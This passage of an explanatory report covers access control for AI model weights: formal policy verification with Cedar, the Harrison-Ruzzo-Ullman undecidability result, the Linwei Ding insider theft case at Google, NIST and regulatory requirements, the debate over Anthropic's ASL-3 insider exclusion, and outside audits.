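2. Add everyone who can act as one of those subjects, change the code it runs, reset its password or edit the list.
3. Repeat the second step for the newly added subjects until a round adds nobody.

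At a small company, for example, the access list lets only the inference server read the final weights. The first round of a search for indirect access adds three engineers who can start programs under the server's account and two administrators who can edit the list. The second round adds four help-desk workers who can reset the administrators' passwords, and the third adds nobody. Ten subjects can therefore reach the weights, although the list names only one. The team should then repeat the search for every copy of the weights.

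This search always ends, because each round either adds a subject or stops. It may include people who would fail in practice, for example because an administrator would notice the password reset. It can also miss a route if its input omits one of the powers involved, such as physical access to a disk.

### Proving what a policy allows

Six tests cover only six of the millions of requests a policy may have to decide. Amazon has built two tools that can check all of them at once. One of them, Zelkova, translates AWS policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which Progent also uses. An AWS customer can use Zelkova to check whether any request from outside the company could read a storage bucket.

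Cedar is a policy language designed for this kind of analysis. *Cedar* (2024) describes its translation into logic as sound and complete, which means the formulas allow exactly what the policies allow. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a solver can compare two sets of policies by searching for a request, together with data about the people and files involved, that one set allows and the other refuses. If the solver proves no such case exists, the two sets are equivalent.

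Suppose a company has these Cedar rules for writing to checkpoints:

```
permit (principal is TrainingJob, action == Action::"write",
        resource is Checkpoint)
when   { principal.run == resource.run };

permit (principal == Job::"repair", action == Action::"write",
        resource is Checkpoint);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"write",
        resource is Checkpoint)
when   { resource.approved };
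```

The first rule lets a training job write its own run's checkpoints. The second lets a repair job write any checkpoint, and the third protects approved checkpoints from everyone. To simplify the policy, an engineer deletes the third rule and adds `unless { resource.approved }` to the first.

Every test involving a training job still gives the same result, but the solver finds that the new policy allows the repair job to write to an approved checkpoint. The third rule in the old policy blocked this. The engineer can restore that rule before anyone uses the new policy.

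The two policies also differ when a checkpoint has no `approved` label. Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, as *How We Built Cedar* explains. In the old policy, the missing label makes Cedar ignore the third rule, so a training job can overwrite the checkpoint. In the new one, Cedar ignores the rule that gives the job permission, so it refuses the overwrite. An error in a `permit` rule can therefore only reduce access, but an error in a `forbid` rule can allow what the rule was meant to block.

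Cedar helps prevent such errors by letting a company write a schema, which describes the kinds of people, programs, files and labels in its system. *AutoCedar* (2026), which presents a method for AI agents to write Cedar policies with a verifier's guidance, explains that a validator compares each policy with the schema. If a policy uses a label called `approved` that is not in the schema, the validator reports the mistake. This check is especially useful when a model writes the rules, because it does not depend on the model's judgment.

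Amazon's developers also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove important properties of Cedar's design. The code that runs is written separately in Rust, so these proofs alone do not rule out mistakes in it.

A solver also checks only the requirements that someone specifies. It can prove that only the release process may write the final weights, but someone has to state that requirement first. The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that every request goes through Cedar, so it would miss a forgotten backup that anyone can read.

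### Why no procedure can check every system

The solver compares policies that stay the same while it searches. It is harder to determine whether someone could gain access later through a series of permitted changes to the permissions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no procedure can determine this for every system.

Their model is an access matrix with a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command may first check that certain cells contain certain permissions. It then performs a list of basic operations, which can add or remove a permission, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

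```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A permission leaks when a command puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. The matrix is safe for that permission if no sequence of commands can lead to a leak. This definition also counts it as a leak when an owner chooses to share a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. To find out whether a contractor could pass on access to a dataset, the company would leave out the data lead, who is supposed to grant it.

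It is sometimes easy to decide whether anyone could ever gain access to a file. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) describes a system in which only someone who already has "read" on a file can grant it to others. If nobody has "read" at the start, nobody can ever get it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the general case is impossible by showing that a matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's permissions over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that changes these permissions, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

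When an access control system simulates a Turing machine, one permission represents the machine's final state and leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always detect leaks could therefore determine whether any Turing machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no procedure can do that.

Systems with tighter limits on their commands escape the result:

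| System | Can a procedure always decide? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any commands | No | Impossible in general |
| One basic operation per command | Yes | NP-complete, like the travelling salesperson problem |
| No commands that create subjects or objects | Yes | PSPACE-complete, so probably exponential time |
| The system of Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) | Yes | Time grows in proportion to the system's size |

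The second of these is too limited for ordinary use, because creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations and each command can do only one. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, contrasts the general case with Jones, Lipton and Snyder's system, which is much faster to check because its rules for passing on permissions are fixed in advance. Those fixed rules also mean that it cannot express many policies a company might want.

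Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was the assumption, in the proof for commands with a single operation, that deletions never matter. They can matter because, under the original definition, removing a permission and putting it back counts as a leak, even though nobody ends up with more access than at the start. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof and proposed a definition of a leak that compares each cell with its original contents. The general problem is undecidable under either definition.

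Harrison and colleagues cautioned that, despite their theorem, it may still be possible to show that a particular system is safe. A real computer can hold only so many files, so whether it is safe is decidable in principle, though the answer may take far too long to compute. For a company, the practical lesson is to restrict who can change permissions and how. If only the data lead can add readers to a dataset, and readers can't pass on their access, the team can check who might get in by examining the lead's account. The team may never be able to work out who could get in if every reader can create accounts, groups and new rules.

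### The Google engineer who had permission

All of these checks test whether somebody can get access they should not have, but Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had permission to see the confidential files he stole.

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI supercomputers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that his job authorized him to access confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's data centres and the AI models they ran. Google restricted the trade secrets in the case to employees whose duties related to them, required two-factor login, and logged file transfers.

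According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He took more than 1,000 files this way from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The conversion helped him avoid immediate detection. The slow pace may have helped too, since an average of about three files a day might not have triggered an alarm for large transfers.

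Google detected a further upload in early December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google suspended his network access and searched his past activity only after learning, on about 29 December, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. The search found the earlier uploads, evidence of which had been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. A full search when Google detected the December upload would have found them three weeks sooner.

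A door log can't confirm who is carrying a badge. Google's security cameras showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days that December when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reported that the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages and said he had "abused his privileged access". In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions remained. The judge sentenced him to one day less than 12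 months in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The two sides disagreed about how tightly Google had restricted the files. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If so, Google could have removed many people from its access lists, which would have made theft by someone else less likely but would not have stopped Ding from taking the files he needed for his own work.

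Narrower permissions might have reduced what he took. His work included software for graphics processors, but the stolen secrets also covered the detailed design of Google's own AI chips. It is hard to judge from outside how much of that he needed, and engineers who build software for a whole data centre need to understand a lot of it.

To protect the files Ding did need, Google would have done better to control where their contents could go. It could have blocked uploads from company laptops to personal cloud accounts, or let employees read the most sensitive designs only on a remote screen that does not allow copying. Either measure would have blocked the route he used, though he could still have photographed the screen.

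## Judging a company's access controls from outside

Customers, regulators and independent researchers cannot inspect an AI company's access control lists directly, so they have to judge its controls from what the company publishes, what it shows an auditor, and what becomes known after an incident.

### Figures a company could publish

A company can reveal a good deal about its controls without helping an attacker. An invented company might publish these figures about its final weights:

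| Measure | Figure | Question it should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights | 12 | How many more could do so through someone else's account? |
| Programs that can read them | 9 | Who can change those programs? |
| Age of the oldest "temporary" grant | 410 days | Why has nobody ended it? |
| Forbidden test requests refused | 1,197 of 1,200 | What did the other three reach? |
| Exceptions to the rules | 8 | Who approved them, and when do they end? |
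| Copies found outside the register | 2 | How long had they been there? |

The number of people on the list can be much smaller than the number who can reach the weights. In the earlier search for indirect access, the list named one subject but ten could reach them, so a company should publish both numbers.

Refusing 1,197 of 1,200 forbidden requests is a success rate of 99.75 percent, but an attacker needs only one of the other three. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If a share p of all forbidden requests would wrongly succeed, the chance that n randomly chosen tests miss every one is

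(1 − p)ⁿ

If a company's access controls fail 1 percent of the time, the chance that they pass 300 independent tests in a row is about 5 percent. A company that passes all 300 can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

Tests alone cannot prove that every route to the weights has an access check. A solver can prove what the written rules allow, but the company also needs a complete list of the copies and of the accounts, programs and physical paths that lead to each. An auditor can check that list by searching randomly chosen servers for weights and comparing the results with it. The list should stay confidential because a thief could use it to find the weights.

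### Policy, enforcement and effect

Suppose a company requires two people to approve any access to the weights. A document stating the rule is evidence of a policy. Logs showing two approvals for every access, and a test in which a request with only one approval was refused, are evidence that the company enforces it. To find out whether the rule stops attackers, the company can hire skilled people to try to steal the weights.

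Evidence that a company has a policy doesn't show that the policy is enforced everywhere, or that enforcing it prevents theft. Anthropic had a policy of filtering out help with biological weapons, but for eleven months the filters did not run on its contractors' platforms. Google enforced its access rules, but Linwei Ding still stole files that those rules allowed him to read.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for plans that included auditing a sample of controls to see whether they worked in practice, and regular attack tests by independent experts. The company committed to sharing the findings with its management, which does not help outsiders unless it also publishes them.

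Bait files can provide evidence about real intruders. In 2024 Anthropic described non-binding plans to plant fake model weights in its systems. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open such a file, so an alert when someone does is a strong sign of an intruder or a dishonest employee. A lack of alerts is much weaker evidence that nobody has broken in or misused their access, because a careful thief might recognise the bait.

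A large count of fixed security issues can be hard to interpret. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This could mean that the systems were weak, the search was thorough, or both. An outsider would need to know how serious the issues were and how many similar ones the company missed.

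### NIST's control and the draft SL5 standard

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, covers least privilege in a control called AC-6. Ten optional additions, called enhancements, make the rule more specific:

| Enhancement | Requirement | Example at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorize named people or roles to use security functions | Only two administrators may edit the weights' access list |
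| 2 | Use an ordinary account for ordinary work | Those administrators read email from another account |
| 3 | Allow privileged commands over a network only for compelling reasons, and record them | Engineers can change storage rules remotely only in an outage |
| 4 | Separate processing areas so that permissions can be narrower | Training and inference run in different environments |
| 5 | Restrict privileged accounts to named people or roles | Researchers cannot hold administrator accounts |
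| 6 | Prohibit privileged access by outsiders | A supplier's staff cannot administer the weights store |
| 7 | Review permissions regularly and remove unneeded ones | The weights' owner checks the list every month |
| 8 | Stop chosen software from running with more privilege than its user | A file converter cannot open files its user cannot |
| 9 | Log the use of privileged functions | The system records every change to the list |
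| 10 | Stop ordinary users from using privileged functions | A researcher cannot turn off the log |

NIST's baseline for systems where a breach would do moderate harm includes enhancements 1, 2, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The baseline for severe harm adds enhancement 3. Neither includes enhancement 8, which would have prevented the attack on Tymshare's billing file if Tymshare had applied it to the compiler.

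NIST lets each organisation decide some details, including how often to review permissions. Two companies can both comply with AC-6 even if one reviews permissions weekly and the other once a year, so an outsider needs to know what each company chose. In its assessment guide, NIST tells assessors to examine documents, interview staff and test the controls. A company that shows an auditor only documents has provided the weakest of these three kinds of evidence.

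The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has the much more ambitious goal of stopping attacks by the most capable states. A company could satisfy every part of AC-6 and still be far from that goal, because such a state might recruit an authorized employee or tamper with hardware before it reaches the data centre. The draft is useful to a company planning a new facility, but neither the EU nor California requires companies to meet it.

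### What Europe and California require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large developers of the most advanced models and relies mainly on disclosure.

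| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights | Name the attackers to be stopped, including insiders and non-state outsiders, then use the listed measures or equivalents | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company protects unreleased weights |
| What the public sees | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, with redactions for security and trade secrets |
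| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office, which receives the company's reports | The state's attorney general can sue; no outside audit required |
| When to report stolen weights | Within five days of learning of a serious breach | Within 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury |

The code is more specific about access. Under it, companies should check permissions every six months and authorize only the people and software that need the weights. Signatories can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

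SB 53 does not set a minimum level of protection, so a company with a weak framework can comply by following that framework. A company that breaks its promises faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only if a regulator discovers the violation. The law's incident rule does not require a company to report the theft of its model weights if nobody was hurt.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and, since August 2026, impose fines. But it does not routinely test every company's access lists. Under both systems, most of the evidence still comes from the company.

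### The dispute over Anthropic's standard

In late 2025, critics argued that Anthropic was probably failing its own ASL-3 security standard because of the cloud companies that run its models. Their argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic had promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal its weights, and its list of attackers included corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from many of their data centres, so machines there hold the weights.
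3. A senior executive at one of those companies could send a team to steal the weights and give it physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights from a machine running the model.

The critics did not think such a theft was likely, but they complained that Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, regardless of how likely that attacker was to try.

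Anthropic's staff gave two replies. One was that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including its partners' clouds, although it could not discuss particular partnerships. The other was that the attack was outside the standard's scope, because the policy excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who could include people at partner companies. The employee who argued this later narrowed the exclusion to people authorized to access the weights. Under that reading, Anthropic still promised to stop attacks by a data-centre worker who can touch a machine but has no permission to access the weights. The employee believed Anthropic was well protected against such workers, but did not know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security.

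Anthropic's policy at the time was ambiguous about who counted as an "insider", but the critics' reading is more natural. The exclusion is in a footnote to the words "internal employees", which would not normally include Amazon's staff. The policy also required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment. However, the footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", and many data-centre workers have that access.

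Another exclusion gives Anthropic a better defence. The policy excluded about ten non-state attackers that had the resources of a state and could develop new attacks using previously unknown flaws. The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be obvious candidates. The critics doubted that the exclusion covered them, partly because a theft from inside would not need such advanced methods, but it depends on what an attacker is capable of, whatever method it uses. If the three companies are excluded, Anthropic did not promise to stop a theft ordered by their executives. It would still have to stop a few data-centre workers acting on their own, because they do not have their employer's resources.

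The fourth step is a factual claim that the policy's wording cannot settle. Defenders of the cloud companies pointed out that AWS designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot access customers' data, and that an outside security firm found no gaps in this design. The critics replied that attackers have often broken into machines they could physically take apart. Better evidence would come from giving hired experts a working server from each provider and having them try to extract a model's weights. Without such a test, the critics have identified a plausible weakness but have not shown that Anthropic failed its standard.

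### What later versions changed

Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the company's reasons. Anthropic's main concern about weapons was that many people might get an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also thought the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk.

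Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy specified the protections required at each level of AI capability. The new one keeps the existing ASL-3 protections as a minimum, but for more capable models it asks developers to make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

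This flexibility makes the company's performance harder to judge. The critics could compare the 2025 policy's list of attackers with the places where Anthropic kept its weights. But an outsider judging a "strong argument" has to decide what counts as strong, and may not see all the evidence. thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument is good enough.

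For models that could automate AI research, the July 2026 version recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But companies that are all subject to a credible safety regime would not have to protect their weights from each other. If the big cloud companies joined such a regime, the recommended security would no longer have to prevent the theft that the critics described. The recommendations also call for protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic presents these as goals for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting them alone.

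In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, saying that this security mattered more as it built its own. According to its published roadmap, it also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. Completing the list would be evidence of enforcement, but the company would still need attack tests to show that the improvements work.

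### Outside review and audits

Anthropic's 2026 policy requires a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments. Anthropic must also arrange a review of all or part of a report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on changes to the policy, asks for one. That review can be private. About once a year, the company also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether the procedures produced good security.

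Other dangerous industries have more experience with outside checks. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report, studied seven systems for enforcing security rules in US industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a successful system needs four things:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
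- clear security requirements
- checks on whether companies meet them
- consequences for companies that do not

When one of these was weak, more companies failed to comply and gaps in security were more common. Mitch and colleagues then rated four options for AI:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
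| Government buys only from authorized developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry runs its own certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on the case studies, interviews and earlier literature. The first option also has the strongest checks, including in-person inspections, government attack tests and whistleblower protection. The two middle options rely on regular scans for flaws and audits by outside firms.

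If several AI companies voluntarily hired outside auditors before anyone had set minimum standards for internal controls, each auditor would have to decide what to check. A good result at one company might then mean much less than the same result at another.

This plan would lack clear requirements and consequences for companies that fall short, which are two of the four things Mitch and colleagues identified. The public might also learn very little from it. An audit would be most useful if the auditors could choose which systems to test, try requests that the controls should refuse, and publish the number of failures and exceptions. Otherwise, a company that pays its auditor and controls what the auditor sees could get a favourable report on the parts of its systems that work best.

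Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would require outside checks. According to Mathur, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and government agencies or licensed firms would have to test models. Evaluators with that much access could find problems that a company's documents omit, but they would also be new insiders whose accounts a thief could steal. They can do most checks on access to the weights by reading logs and access lists and watching tests, without permission to read the weights themselves.

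### Whether strict access slows research

Researchers lose time when they wait for approval, move their work to an isolated network or do without a tool that needs direct access to the weights. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security rules could limit innovation and make it harder for small firms to compete. Supporters of strict access reply that better interfaces can recover much of the loss, because most researchers need the results of an experiment rather than a copy of the model.

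Suppose 200 researchers each lose two hours of a 40-hour week to access controls. Together they lose 400 hours a week, which is the work of ten people, or 5 percent of their working time. If a new interface removes the delay for 80 percent of their tasks, and every task is delayed equally, the loss falls to 80 hours, or 1 percent. But the remaining tasks may be the unusual experiments that lead to discoveries. The calculation also leaves out experiments that researchers never try because getting access seems too much trouble.

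Neither side has much direct evidence. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to better protect its weights. Amodei called this substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of the six-to-12-month lead he estimated US models have over Chinese ones. However, the delay also gave the company time for alignment work, and it happened only once, so it does not show how much access controls slow research from week to week.

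The evidence for better interfaces is just as indirect. In 2024, Anthropic planned easy-to-use research tools that do not give direct access to the weights. By November 2026, it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments. A company competing to build the best model would probably not do this if it expected research to become impossibly slow. But it might accept a considerable slowdown to prevent a theft, so outsiders cannot infer the size of the slowdown from its decision.

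A company could measure the loss by giving a new interface to half its research teams, chosen at random, a few months before the rest. It could then compare how long experiments take, how many the teams abandon, and how often they still ask for direct access. Those requests would also show the security team which jobs the interface does not yet support.
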